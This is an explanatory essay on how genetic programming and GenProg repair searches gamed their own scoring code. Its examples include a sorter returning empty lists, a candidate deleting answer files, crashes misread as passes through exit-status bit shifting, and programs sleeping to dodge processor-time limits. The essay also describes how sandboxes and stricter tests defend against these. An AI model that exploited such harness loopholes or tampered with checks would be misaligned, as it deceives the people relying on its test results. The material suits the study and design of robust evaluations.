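# Genetic programs and simple learners gaming their own evaluation code

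## How an evolving program is scored

In genetic programming, a computer makes altered copies of programs, runs them, and keeps the copies that score best. The score comes from a fitness function, which is code that turns what a program did into a number. This number is meant to measure how well a program does some task, but in some well-known cases it did not. A search meant to repair a buggy sorting program produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests for sorted order. In another experiment, a program deleted the files holding the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that program and all its competitors. An evolved player in a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe won many matches by choosing squares so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

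*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects these stories and many like them from the researchers who ran the experiments. To understand how programs get such scores, it helps to know what the search does with a program and then follow one through its evaluation.

### The loop

Evolution can happen wherever there is replication, variation and selection, and as Lehman and colleagues explain, a computer can supply all of them cheaply. Copying a data structure in memory does for replication, and randomly changing parts of the copy does for variation. Selection usually works the way a horse breeder works, with the fitness function in the breeder's place. (Some systems have no fitness function at all. Their programs compete for processor time or storage, and the ones that copy themselves fastest take over.)

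In genetic programming, the things copied are programs. Langdon (2008) describes the standard procedure in *Genetic Programming*. It begins with a population of random programs. The computer runs each one and calculates its fitness. It then picks one or two programs at a time, with a probability that depends on fitness, and makes new programs from them. Poli lists the ways of doing this: reproduction copies a program unchanged, crossover recombines randomly chosen parts of two programs, and mutation makes a random change to one. The computer then runs and scores the new programs, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule applies. The result is the best program found so far. Each program that the search generates and scores along the way is called a candidate program, or candidate.

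In this basic form, the evaluation returns only a candidate's fitness to the search, not its running time, what it printed or the files it wrote. Only relative fitness matters, because a candidate leaves more copies by scoring higher than the others in its population.

### GenProg

Several of the best-documented cases come from GenProg, a system for repairing bugs in existing C programs that Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest introduced in 2009. It starts from a nearly correct program, so its first population consists of slightly altered versions of that program rather than random code. *GenProg*, the full account that Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues published in 2012, reports that the system found patches for bugs in 16 C programs, in about six minutes on average. A patch here is a set of changes that makes the program pass all its tests.

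The user supplies the source code and a set of tests. Each test consists of an input and a check that determines whether the output passes. The program already passes the "positive" tests, which represent everything it must continue to do. At least one "negative" test fails, and it represents the bug.

GenProg only rearranges statements that the program already contains, because its designers guessed that a program with a mistake in one place probably handles a similar situation correctly somewhere else. The 2012 version deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps two statements. Later versions delete, insert or replace statements, according to *Current challenges in automatic software repair* (Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer, 2013). GenProg mostly edits statements that the program executes while failing the bug test, which keeps the search away from irrelevant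 code.

Later versions also store a candidate as a list of edits, such as "delete statement 10", instead of a whole altered program, because whole programs took too much memory. For at least 36 of 105 bugs in one collection, a population of 40 to 80 complete programs did not fit into 1.7 gigabytes. With edit lists, crossover cuts two lists and exchanges the pieces.

The fitness function is a weighted count of passed tests:

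fitness(P) = W_pos × (positive tests that P passes) + W_neg × (negative tests that P passes)

In the 2012 experiments, W_pos was 1 and W_neg was 10, so fixing the bug counted for more than preserving any single piece of existing behaviour. A candidate that does not compile scores zero.

A small web server called nullhttpd shows how the weights affect scores. An attacker could crash it or take it over by sending a request that gave its own length as a negative number. Le Goues and colleagues used six positive tests and one negative test for the bug, so the original program scores 6 and a full repair scores 16. They warn about a candidate whose request-handling function returns without doing anything. The attack no longer crashes this server, but it serves no pages either. If the bug test only checks whether the server is still running, the candidate fails all six positive tests but passes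 the negative one. It then scores 10 and outranks the original, which works except under attack. The bug test in the actual experiment also requested the index page after the attack and failed any candidate that did not return it. Under that test the do-nothing server scores 0, and GenProg discards it.

GenProg selects survivors either in proportion to fitness or through small random tournaments. The survivors fill half of the next generation, and crossover and mutation supply new variants. To save time, the 2013 version runs each candidate on all the negative tests but only a random sample of the positive ones, then runs the full suite only on the candidates that do best on the sample. The search stops when a candidate passes every test, or when it runs out of time or generations. GenProg then drops any edits in the winning patch that don't affect a test result.

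Relying on tests alone was controversial at the time. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) concede that tests are only a partial specification, so one can always construct a program that passes them but fails the full specification. They note that tests remain the de facto standard in the field, including for newer repair methods based on machine learning. Formal specifications would be safer, but few real programs have them.

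### One evaluation from start to finish

In practice, whether a program "passes a test" in the arithmetic above depends on a chain of small programs and files, each of which can affect the score.

A simple example is IntroClass, a benchmark of students' faulty solutions to beginners' exercises, such as finding the median of three numbers. GenProg first applies a candidate's edits and compiles the result. It then calls a test script with two arguments, the compiled program and a label such as p1 or n1 for the first positive or first negative test. The script runs the candidate on a stored input and collects what it prints. According to Autorepair Benchmark Suite's *IntroClass ReadMe*, each input file, such as 1.in, has an ordinary file next to it, 1.out, containing the output of a reference implementation. For this benchmark, the check compares the candidate's output with this reference output.

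The verdict then returns to GenProg as an exit status, a small number that every process passes to the process that started it. In the scripts for a companion benchmark of larger programs, 0 means that the candidate passed and any other number means that it failed (Le Goues, 2014, *ManyBugs/README*). GenProg adds up the weights of the tests passed and stores the total as the candidate's fitness. The test harness is the set of scripts that run a candidate, collect its output and exit status, and report pass or fail.

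GrammaTech's *Evaluation*, a page from the manual of a software library for evolving programs, gives a few lines of code that score a mutated program for computing greatest common divisors. The code builds the program, calls a test script twelve times, and counts how often the exit status is 0. In the manual's results for ten mutants with one edit each, six scored 0 and four scored 10. A search based on those scores can't distinguish among the four, even if one of them reached its 10 in some peculiar way. Scores vary even less in GenProg, where about 99% of candidates have identical test results, according to *Automated Program Repair*, a set of lecture slides on the system.

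Scoring larger programs involves more of the machine. In the ManyBugs setup that Le Goues documents, a script copies each candidate's files into one shared source directory and rebuilds the program there. The test script takes the name of a compiled program as an argument but mostly ignores it and tests whatever is currently in the shared directory. A helper program stops any test that uses too much processor time and reports a failure. GenProg stores results in a cache file on disk and reuses them when a later candidate has identical source text, so a wrong entry could remain after the run that caused it.

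All this fits into one line:

score = E(output, R, H)

E is the whole evaluation, including the harness, the checks and the final count. The output is the candidate's answer. R is the reference data, such as the .out files. H is the part of the machine's state that the evaluation depends on: the directory with the compiled program, the running processes, the free memory, the clock and the cache.

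H makes no difference in a well-behaved test, but it can change the score in others. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a keynote talk about GenProg and its rivals, gives examples from large open-source projects. Some tests pass if today's date is earlier than 31 December 2012, and others compare the modification times of files with fixed values. Under such tests, a candidate could print the same output on two consecutive days and get different scores.

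### Loopholes and tampering

A candidate is a running program, often on the same machine as the files and processes that will score it, so running it can change R and H. Its score is therefore E(output, R′, H′), where R′ and H′ are the reference data and the machine state after the candidate has run. People who design a fitness function tend to focus on the output. They write checks for the outputs that deserve a high score and treat R and H as fixed.

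A loophole lets a candidate score well without doing the task while leaving R and H unchanged (R′ = R and H′ = H). The evaluation runs exactly as written, on the data its author intended, but gives a high score to an output that does not deserve one. The sorter with its empty list is an example. In tampering, running the candidate changes R or H, as when it deletes the answer files. The code of E may still run as written, but on altered inputs. A stricter check closes a loophole and may also help against tampering, for which another option is to put R and H where the candidate cannot reach them. Le Goues and colleagues suggested running the tests in a virtual machine or similar sandbox, with a time limit. This protects the rest of the computer, but it protects the score only if the answer files and the harness are outside the sandbox.

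Only changes to things the evaluation depends on should count as tampering. Otherwise the definition would cover every program, because any running program uses some memory and moves some data around. Weimer mentions GenProg candidates, running on computers rented from Amazon, that sent developers so much email that Amazon warned the team it looked like a spammer. No score depended on the email, so sending it was not tampering in this sense.

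Tampering is selected if it gives a candidate a better score than its rivals, because the search then makes more copies of that candidate and the behaviour spreads. Otherwise it is accidental. The tic-tac-toe player's tampering was selected. The result of the match depended on its opponents' programs running, and its move crashed them, so it won. Some of the GenProg candidates on Weimer's list did damage that looks just as hostile but gave them no such advantage. They allocated memory in an endless loop until Linux, which kills processes when memory runs out, killed GenProg itself, which ended the search for every candidate. Others killed the shell that had launched them. Whether that improves a candidate's score depends on what the harness records when a test ends without a proper verdict.

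The deleted answer files are hard to classify. According to Lehman and colleagues, the deletion gave perfect scores to other programs as well as the one that deleted the files. That program would then have had no advantage over the others, which would make the tampering accidental. If the harness had restored the files before scoring each new candidate, only the program that deleted them would have benefited, and the same deletion would have been selected. So whether tampering is selected or accidental depends partly on how long a change lasts and which candidates are scored during that time.

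None of this requires intent, and neither the candidate nor the search has to represent the evaluator. Lehman and colleagues say outright that evolution "lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity", even though their stories are full of cheating and mischief. Weimer compared program repair to a whining child who got into the bath as told but never washed. The comparison describes the results well, but a child knows what the bath was for, while GenProg picks a statement and an edit at random and later receives a score. If a program contains a call that removes a temporary file, a random edit can move that call to a place where the variable holds a different file name. If the check needed the file that is now deleted, the score may go up. The search would then copy that candidate because its score was higher, which is the same reason it copies a correct repair.

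## A sorter that passes by returning nothing

The sorter that always returned an empty list came from a trial of GenProg at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. The original program sometimes put numbers in the wrong order, and the researchers' tests checked only whether the numbers in each output were in order. The patch skipped the sorting, and according to Lehman and colleagues, the tests scored its empty list as "not being out of order". Neither their account nor Weimer's, which is one slide in his keynote, includes the program's code or the number of tests, but those details aren't needed to explain the result.

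### Why an empty list counts as sorted

A list x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is sorted if xᵢ ≤ xᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1. An empty list has no neighbouring pairs to break this rule, so it is sorted. Logicians call this vacuous truth. In the same way, "every phone in this room is off" is true of a room with no phones.

Code behaves the same way. The obvious check loops through the list and reports a failure when a number is smaller than the one before it. On an empty list the loop runs zero times, so the check reports a pass. The check has no bug, since an empty list is sorted, and an empty output is correct when the input is empty. But the check never compares the output with the input, so it would pass an empty output for any input, and testing a hundred more inputs would not have changed the result.

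The empty sorter therefore gets the highest possible fitness, the same as a correct sorter. GenProg returns whichever of the two it generates first.

The order check would have been a reasonable quick test of a human programmer's fix, because someone told that a sorter misplaces numbers wouldn't respond by deleting the numbers. The lecture slides in *Automated Program Repair* make the same point about test suites in general, whose writers assume that developers are reasonable people and rarely test for "creative" or adversarial solutions.

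### What a sorter has to do

A full specification of sorting has two parts. For an input x and an output y:

1. y is in order: yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every i.
2. y is a rearrangement of x: every value occurs as many times in y as in x.

Both must hold for every possible input. The slides suggest pre- and post-conditions of this kind as a remedy, which state what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. A test can check both parts without knowing the correct answer in advance, by going through the output once and counting the values.

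Take the input [3,1,2], and consider all the lists of at most three numbers that use only 1, 2 and 3. There are 40 of them. The order check alone accepts 20, including [], [2] and [1,1,3]. If the output must also be as long as the input, 10 remain, and [3,3,3] is one of them. Requiring a rearrangement leaves only [1,2,3]. (The counting matters when values repeat. For the input [2,1,2], a check that asked only for the right length and the same set of values would accept [1,1,2].)

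That settles what the output should be for one input, but not whether the program can sort. Here is a short program that can't:

```
1  n = length of a
2  for i from 1 to n-1:
3      if a[i] > a[i+1]:
4          t = a[i]
5          a[i] = a[i+1]
6          a[i+1] = t
7  print the first n numbers of a
8  exit
```

The program goes through the list once and swaps any neighbours that are in the wrong order. On [3,1,2] this moves the 3 to the end and prints [1,2,3], which meets both parts of the specification. On [3,2,1] it prints [2,1,3]. A correct version would repeat the pass until nothing needed swapping. If [3,1,2] were the only test, even the strictest check would pass this program.

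### Sixteen edits by hand

Suppose this is the program to repair, with [3,1,2] as the positive test and [3,2,1] as the negative one. The tests read whatever the program prints, and all variables start at 0. Each of the sixteen simple edits either deletes one of the eight statements or inserts a copy of the exit statement after one of them. A loop or "if" statement includes everything inside it, so deleting line 2 also removes lines 3 to 6. The last row of the table adds one more edit, which inserts a copy of the whole loop after the original.

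| Edit | Output for [3,1,2] | Output for [3,2,1] | Strictest check passed on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | [1,2,3] | [2,1,3] | None |
| Delete 1 or 7 | [] | [] | Ordered |
| Delete 2 or 3 | [3,1,2] | [3,2,1] | None |
| Delete 4 | [1,0,2] | [2,0,1] | None |
| Delete 5 | [3,3,3] | [3,3,3] | Ordered, equal length |
| Delete 6 | [1,1,2] | [2,1,1] | None |
| Delete 8 | [1,2,3] | [2,1,3] | None |
| Exit after 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | [] | [] | Ordered |
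| Exit after 7 or 8 | [1,2,3] | [2,1,3] | None |
| Copy the loop after itself | [1,2,3] | [1,2,3] | Ordered, same elements |

Nine of the sixteen edits pass the order check on both inputs, and eight of those nine print nothing. Without line 1, n stays at 0, so the loop never runs and the program prints none of the list. With an exit after line 4, 5 or 6, the program stops as soon as it meets a pair in the wrong order. It prints lists that are already sorted and nothing for the rest, so it passes the order check on every input.

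Deleting line 5 breaks the swap, so the program overwrites each number that is smaller than its left neighbour with that neighbour. Each position in the output then holds the largest number up to that point in the input. The output is always in order and the right length, so you can only detect the error by checking that the output is a rearrangement of the input.

With the copied loop, the patched program also meets the full specification on both tests, because two passes are enough to sort any list of three numbers. But given [4,3,2,1], it prints [2,1,3,4]. GenProg can make this edit because it can insert a copy of any statement, including a whole loop.

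Anyone can make such a table before starting a search, and software engineers have a standard technique that does much the same. In mutation testing, they make small changes to a working program and see whether the tests notice. *Automated Program Repair* describes repair as the dual of this technique, which in words comes to:

- Program repair succeeds if there is some changed program that passes every test.
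- Mutation testing succeeds if every changed program fails at least one test.

For the same set of changes, each statement negates the other. If the tests miss a change during mutation testing, a repair search could return that change as a patch. The match is imperfect because mutation testing starts from a program that passes its tests, while repair starts from one that fails. Still, deleting the print statement from a working sorter would have exposed the weak order check in a few seconds.

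### The web server that stopped accepting POST

GenProg's first repair of the web server nullhttpd went wrong in a related way. An attacker could crash or take over the server by sending a request of negative length. The attack used POST, the type of request that browsers use to send data to a server, such as a completed form. According to Weimer's slides, GenProg had five tests of normal behaviour and one bug to fix, and its fix removed the POST function. After a sixth test was added, GenProg produced a high-quality repair.

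The slides put this on "Day 1" of GenProg, but *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) describes it as a deliberate experiment. Five of the six positive tests sent GET requests, for an index page, a blank page, a missing page, an icon and a directory, and the sixth sent a POST request. To find out how much the tests mattered, the researchers left out the sixth and ran GenProg again. The patched server answered every POST request with a "bad request" error. Both accounts may be true, if an early surprise later became an experiment.

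With all six tests, GenProg found a patch that kept POST working. The vulnerable function trusted the length stated in the request. The patch made the server use another function already in the program, which copied POST data only after checking that the length was greater than zero. About 36% of runs found a repair, and those runs took a little over eight minutes on average.

The GET tests were stricter than the sorting tests, since a server that returned nothing would fail them. But no test sent an ordinary POST request, so removing POST handling eliminated the bug without lowering the score.

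Weimer and colleagues say openly that their method "aggressively prunes functionality" that no test protects. They give two more examples from the same set of ten programs. For indent, which tidies the layout of source code, the patch cured an infinite loop by removing the handling of one style of comment. For a Tetris game called atris, it removed the line that worked out where a player's preferences file was, which left everyone with the default settings. (Other researchers later measured how many of GenProg's published patches only delete functionality.)

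Losing a feature to a patch is sometimes acceptable. Weimer and colleagues defend the POST patch as a quick fix, and consider it safer than the common practice of switching an attacked server to read-only mode. Le Goues and colleagues describe a patch for the web language PHP that closed a security hole but also disabled replacing single characters in text. When they replayed recorded web traffic, the share of PHP requests whose answers changed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. Whether a deletion matters depends on what people use the program for. A web server can still serve pages without POST, but a sorter that returns nothing is useless.

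### Questions to ask of a test

After these experiences, Weimer suggested asking three questions about any test that will guide a repair search:

- Can the empty program pass it?
- Can an infinite loop pass it?
- Can a program that always crashes pass it?

He gives two examples of bad tests. One passes any program that finishes within ten seconds, including an empty program or one that crashes at once. The other checks only that some forbidden text is missing from the output, so a program that prints nothing passes.

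The order check fails the first question. It may also fail the third, because a sorter that crashes before printing leaves empty output too, unless the harness counts the crash as a failure. A test that only checks whether a web server is still running fails the second, since a server stuck in a loop is still running.

These questions are more useful than the sanity check that Weimer's team had already added to GenProg, which confirms that the original program compiles, passes the ordinary tests and fails the bug test. That check caught many problems with setting up experiments, but a sorter that misorders some lists still passes it. The check runs the tests only on the program to be repaired, and the trouble comes from how the tests score the programs that the search will generate.

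Weimer's questions have limits too. For a check of order and equal length on the input [3,1,2], the answer to all three is "no", but the check still accepts the program that prints [3,3,3]. The answers are also "no" for the five GET tests for nullhttpd, since none of the three useless programs could return the right index page. Each question covers a single test, so the answers can't show that the suite is missing a whole type of request.

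### What more tests fixed

Both patches exploited loopholes without tampering. Running the candidates in a sandbox would not have changed their scores, because their outputs would have been the same.

Weimer reports that adding better tests led to better repairs in both cases. One new input was enough for the server, but the sorter's extra tests must have checked something other than order, because an empty list passes an order check whatever the input.

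However, no number of tests covers every input, so a faulty program like the two-pass sorter can pass even when the check itself is complete. The crudest such program just stores the answers to the tests. GenProg's design offers some protection against this, because the existing statements provide little material for building a table of answers. In 2012, Le Goues and colleagues tested the repaired programs on new inputs and found preliminary evidence that the patches had not memorised the old ones. It is harder to rule out a procedure that works for short lists but fails for longer ones.

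Tests also have a cost. Each one takes time to run on every candidate, and Weimer and colleagues warn that too many will slow the search and restrict it. They suggest five as a reasonable minimum from their experiments, but five is also the number with which nullhttpd lost its POST function, so the number alone is a poor guide. Weimer later wrote the relation as a formula:

repair quality = min(technique, test suite)

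On this view, improving the search stops helping once the tests are weaker than the search. The Lincoln Laboratory tests scored a working sorter no higher than a program that returned an empty list, so even a faster search would not have favored the sorter.

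## Answer files, exit codes and time limits within a program's reach

A test that compares a program's output with a stored correct answer would have failed the empty sorter. But the stored answer is a file, and in at least one GenProg experiment a candidate program deleted it.

### Two accounts of the deleted answers

Weimer described one case on a single slide of his 2013 keynote. His group was using GenProg to repair programs in binary or assembly form, and the tests compared your-output.txt with trusted-output.txt. GenProg's repair deleted trusted-output.txt and output nothing.

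Lehman and colleagues give a different account, in which the fitness function rewarded programs for producing output close to the target output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although the researchers could see that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the target files, which gave it and all its peers perfect scores.

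Both accounts come from the same group. Weimer is one of the many co-authors of the 2018 collection, along with Eric Schulte and Stephanie Forrest, who worked with him on assembly repair. So the accounts are first-hand but not independent. There is little reason to doubt that a candidate deleted its answer files, but the details are less certain. Only Lehman and colleagues report an important detail, that the other candidates got perfect scores too.

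They cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) as their source. Assembly code is the low-level instructions that a compiler makes from source code. The four-page paper doesn't mention deleted files, and its experiments don't quite fit the story. The fitness function was the usual weighted count of passed tests, not a measure of how close the output came to a target. Each search also stopped once it had a program that passed every test, so it would not have filled up with perfect candidates. The deletion may have happened in an earlier trial, or in the group's later work on binary files.

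Schulte's 2014 dissertation, *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, covers both the assembly and the binary work at length but doesn't include the story of a candidate overwriting the answers with its own output. It mentions scoring outputs by how close they come to the answer only as an idea for future research. None of these sources describes the overwriting.

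### How a comparison can pass without an answer

Neither account includes the test code. The following reconstructions show two ways in which it could have gone wrong, one for each account.

```
RECONSTRUCTION A (fits Weimer's slide)
  answer = contents of trusted-output.txt, or "" if there is no such file
  output = contents of your-output.txt
  if output equals answer: pass
  otherwise: fail

RECONSTRUCTION B (fits Lehman and colleagues)
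  differences = 0
  for each target file that exists:
      differences = differences + number of lines that differ
  score = -differences
```

In A, deleting the file makes the correct answer empty, so a candidate passes only if it prints nothing. That would explain why Weimer's slide mentions both the deletion and the missing output.

In B, no target files are left, so the loop runs zero times and every candidate gets the best possible score of 0, whatever its output. The empty sorter passed vacuously in the same way, because it left no numbers to check.

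Mistakes like these are easy to make with diff, the standard Unix tool for comparing files. If one of the files is missing, diff writes an error message to a separate error channel and nothing to its normal output. A script that counts the lines of normal output then finds no differences, as in B. With the option -N, diff treats a missing file as empty, as in A. Without -N, the exit status does show the problem, because it is 0 if the files are the same, 1 if they differ and 2 if something went wrong. But a script that fails candidates only when the status is 1 would pass a candidate when the status is 2.

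Checking that the answer file exists before comparing anything would stop both versions, but not a candidate that emptied the file instead of deleting it. Opening a file for writing often empties it, and a candidate that prints nothing would then match it exactly. It is safer for the harness to read all the answers into its own memory before it runs any candidate, since later changes to the files then can't affect the score.

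Weimer's comment on the slide is "Garbage In, Garbage Out". This fairly describes the sorting tests, which were too weak from the start. It fits the answer file less well, because that file was presumably fine when the search began.

### Who gains from a deletion

In Lehman and colleagues' version, the deletion was accidental tampering, because it gave the candidate no lead over its rivals. When GenProg selects in proportion to fitness, the chance of choosing candidate i from a population of N is

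P(i) = f(i) / (f(1) + f(2) + … + f(N))

where f(i) is its fitness. If everyone has the same perfect score, each candidate's chance is 1/N. The assembly experiments used a population of 40 and small tournaments, in which the best of three randomly chosen candidates became a parent. If all 40 have the same score, every tournament is a tie, and with ties broken at random each candidate again has one chance in 40. The edit that caused the deletion would spread no faster than an edit that did nothing.

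There is a small exception if the harness scores candidates one after another. If the tenth of 40 candidates deletes the files, the first nine keep the scores they earned, while the other 31, including the tenth, get perfect scores. If the last candidate deletes them, it alone gets a perfect score and is more likely to be selected as a parent of the next generation. The advantage doesn't last, because every candidate in the next generation also gets a perfect score.

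In Reconstruction A, by contrast, once the file is gone, a rival that prints the correct answer fails and a candidate that prints nothing passes. Deleting the file while printing nothing therefore helps the candidate and hurts most of its competitors, so this would be selected tampering. But if nobody restores the file after the first deletion, any later candidate can pass by printing nothing, whether or not it inherited the instruction to delete the file.

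In both versions, the search reports a false success. Under B, the program it returns may not even be the candidate that removed the files, so someone could read all its edits and find nothing to do with files.

Under B, edits no longer affect any test result, so GenProg's final clean-up of unnecessary edits could remove them all and return the original, buggy program as its own repair.

Repeating GenProg's sanity check after the search takes little effort and would expose B, since the original program would now pass the bug test. It would miss A if the original still prints something and fails as before. To catch both, you can put back fresh copies of the answer files and test the winner again.

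### Where the power to delete came from

A candidate program deleted something even though GenProg doesn't write new code. In the assembly experiments, the edits applied to whole instructions and never changed part of one.

Many programs already contain a call that deletes a file, such as a scratch file that they no longer need. In C, the call and the name of the file usually form a single statement, which GenProg moves or deletes as a whole. In assembly they are separate:

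```
1  put the address of the text "scratch.tmp" in the argument register
2  call unlink
```

A register is a small store inside the processor, and unlink is the Unix function that deletes a file. If a mutation deletes line 1, the program still calls unlink, but with whatever address the register contains. If that is the address of another file's name, the program deletes that file instead. Schulte and colleagues count this finer control as an advantage of assembly code. For example, it can fix a call whose arguments are in the wrong order, which GenProg could not do directly in C.

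A mutated program can also run instructions that its author never put there. Schulte and colleagues often saw "stack smashing" errors, in which a program overwrites the memory that stores where a function should return. If the system doesn't stop such a program in time, the processor may jump almost anywhere, including into library code that deletes files. They warned that their method could run arbitrary code on the test machine.

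Schulte's dissertation describes a search for ways to reduce the energy used by a financial benchmark called blackscholes. On one type of processor, the search copied an existing line containing a literal address, which is data, into the program's instructions. The processor treated the address's bytes as an instruction nobody had written, a jump out of a loop. The loop only repeated a quick calculation to make the benchmark run longer, so the results stayed the same while energy use fell by about 92%.

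A candidate program can delete an answer file only if the operating system permits it. Unix grants permissions to user accounts, and a candidate normally runs under the same account as the program that started it. If that account can delete the answer files, so can the candidate. Making the files read-only doesn't prevent this, because Unix treats a deletion as a change to the directory. To prevent it, the candidate has to run under an account that can't write to the directory containing the answers.

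It is unknown how the candidate got the right file names, because neither account identifies the program or the edit. The simplest explanation is a misdirected call, but that is a guess.

### A crash that counted as a pass

While repairing bugs in PHP, GenProg passed the tests without touching any files by producing a version of PHP that always crashed. The researchers had connected PHP's own test harness to GenProg with a script they wrote. According to Weimer, the two sides sometimes interpreted an exit status differently, so a crash registered as a pass.

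The disagreement is possible because the number that Unix gives to a waiting parent process contains more than the exit code. On Linux, for a process that has ended:

number = 256 × exit code + 128 × dump + signal

A program that finishes by itself sets its own exit code to report whether it succeeded. The signal value is the number of the signal that killed the program, or 0 if none did. "Dump" is 1 if the system saved a copy of the program's memory for debugging, and otherwise 0. A program that tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use gets a segmentation fault, signal 11.

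A script recovers the exit code by shifting the number right by eight bits, which is the same as dividing by 256 and dropping the remainder. This works only if the program finished by itself.

| How the program ended | Number | Shifted right by 8 bits | Lowest 7 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit code 0, a pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exit code 1, a failure | 256 | 1 | 0 |
| Segmentation fault | 11 | 0 | 11 |
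| Segmentation fault with a memory dump | 139 | 0 | 11 |
| Killed by signal 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

A script that checks only the shifted number gets 0 for every crash and counts it as a pass. It can avoid this error by checking the lowest seven bits first and using the exit code only if they are 0.

Weimer describes a mix-up over bit shifting but doesn't give the code, so the table illustrates how it can happen. A shell, the program that runs typed commands and scripts, can also change the result. When a command dies of signal 11, the shell that ran it usually exits normally with code 139, which is 128 + 11. The parent process then receives 139 × 256 = 35,584. Shifting that right by eight bits gives 139, a failure. The same careless script therefore gets the right result only when there is a shell in between. Two scripts can each follow a sensible convention and still produce nonsense together,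 and Weimer asked his audience whose fault this would be at a company.

The same number may also have to represent failures the candidate didn't cause. Weimer points out that a test can fail because the whole machine ran out of memory or because the program under test did. A repair search needs to distinguish between these cases, since only the second is a reason to give the candidate a low score.

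This was a loophole, because the crashing program left the files and the harness alone. But it was in a different place from the sorter's. The order check accepted a bad output, whereas here it hardly mattered what PHP's tests checked, since a crash produced a pass before anyone compared any output. Adding more tests would have given the crashing program more passes. (Some later repair experiments had a bigger hole of this kind, because they accepted any program with an exit code of 0.)

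A crash is one of the easiest things for a random edit to cause. Deleting the statement that gives a pointer its value is often enough. If every crash counts as a pass, a program that crashes on every test has the highest possible fitness, and the search stops.

Weimer's question about whether a program that always crashes can pass a test is therefore also worth asking about the whole harness. Running such a program through the complete chain of scripts takes a minute, and in this case it would have shown the problem before the search started.

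### Programs that sleep

Random edits often create infinite loops, so a harness has to stop programs that run too long. It can limit processor time, which counts only the seconds the processor spends on the program, or elapsed time, as shown by a wall clock.

When a program is stuck in a loop, its processor time and elapsed time increase at the same rate. When it is sleeping or waiting for input that never arrives, elapsed time increases but processor time barely does. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which got past tests that used processor time to detect infinite loops.

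Weimer writes that the programs slept "to avoid" these tests, and Lehman and colleagues write that GenProg produced them "in response" to the limit. That makes it sound as if sleeping raised the score. Whether it did depends on how the test reached its verdict. Here is a test under which it would:

```
start the program
wait 10 seconds
if it has used more than 5 seconds of processor time: fail
otherwise: pass
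```

A program can pass a negative test for an infinite loop by sleeping forever if the test measures CPU time. A program that still loops uses close to ten seconds of CPU time and fails, while one that sleeps uses almost none and passes. The test might look reasonable, but it ranks a candidate that sleeps above one that still loops.

If the limit is only a safety device, a program gains nothing by sleeping. Suppose the harness kills a program after five seconds of processor time but otherwise waits for it to finish. The harness then waits forever for the sleeping program, which never receives a score and so can't be copied, and the whole search stops. Lehman and colleagues place the limit in the fitness function, which suits the first reading better, but neither account gives enough detail to be sure.

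A limit on elapsed time catches both sleeping and looping programs. But elapsed time depends on what else the machine is doing, so a correct program may fail on a busy computer. A generous limit reduces this risk. In one set of experiments in Schulte's dissertation, the tests could take up to roughly ten times as long as they did with the original program, and any variant that took longer counted as a failure.

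Time limits also have to cover compilation, not only tests. Some programs, such as interpreters for programming languages, run a version of themselves while they are being built. If a candidate version of such a program contains an infinite loop, compiling it may never end. Weimer's group had prepared for infinite loops during tests but not during compilation. Schulte and colleagues had a similar problem because the compiler and assembler themselves often stalled on mutated assembly code.

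### Damage without a reward

Some candidates killed their parent shell or used up memory until Linux killed GenProg, but there is no sign that this raised their scores.

When Linux chooses a process to kill, it tends to pick one that is using a lot of memory. GenProg kept a whole population of programs in memory, so it may have been a likely target, although Weimer calls the choice random.

The following table sorts the cases by their effect on the candidate's own score.

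| Behaviour | Effect on its score | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the answers, and every candidate becomes perfect | No better than its rivals | Accidental tampering |
| Deletes the answers and prints nothing, and a missing answer counts as empty | Passes while rivals that print something fail | Selected tampering |
| Always crashes, and the scripts misread the exit status | Passes every test | Loophole |
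| Sleeps, and the test looks only at processor time | Passes | Loophole |
| Sleeps, and the harness waits for it to finish | No score | Only damage |
| Kills the shell that started it | No known gain | Accidental tampering |
| Uses up memory until Linux kills GenProg | None, because the search ends | Accidental tampering |

Which of these labels fits a behaviour depends on the harness. Suppose a candidate kills its parent shell with signal 9 while GenProg's script is waiting for that shell. The script receives the number 9 and, if it contains the shifting mistake, converts it to an exit code of 0 and records a pass. A candidate that would only do damage under a careful script would then get a perfect result, and the search would favour programs that attack their shells.

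It is also hard to know how common the damaging cases were. Researchers notice when a search stops or Amazon sends a warning, but a candidate that deletes a file nobody needs may go unrecorded. Random edits can also produce the same behaviour many times even if it has no effect on the score.

### Keeping candidates away from the harness

Schulte and colleagues ran their assembly programs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps its contents separate from the real one. They also set an eight-second limit on each test and on turning a mutated program into an executable file. Linux's security measures routinely stopped variants that corrupted their memory.

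This was not enough for every program. Some variants did not respond to the standard signals for ending a process. (Unix programs can ignore signal 15, a request to stop, but not signal 9.) Schulte and colleagues excluded atris, a Tetris game, and flex, a tool that generates text-scanning code, from their experiments because the tests for them did not sufficiently isolate "runaway and ill-behaved variants".

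Leaving out atris and flex was sensible, but it affects how to read the results. The paper reports an average success rate of 34% for assembly repair across seven programs, all of which had tests that could contain what the search produced. Schulte's dissertation reports experiments that include atris and flex. In those experiments, assembly repair never succeeded on atris and succeeded on flex in only 1% of attempts.

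A time limit gives little protection against damage that happens quickly. A program can delete a file in a fraction of a second and fill several gigabytes of memory in less than eight seconds. Memory needs a separate limit, which a virtual machine provides because a program inside it can use only that machine's memory.

The dissertation describes a more elaborate arrangement for repairing security holes in the software of a home router made by NETGEAR. The search ran on a server and used 32 virtual machines. For each candidate, a script on the server copied the program into one of the machines, where a second script ran it and reported one of three results:

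- Pass meant that the program finished and gave the correct result.
- Fail meant that it finished with an incorrect result.
- Error meant that it crashed or ended with a non-zero exit code.

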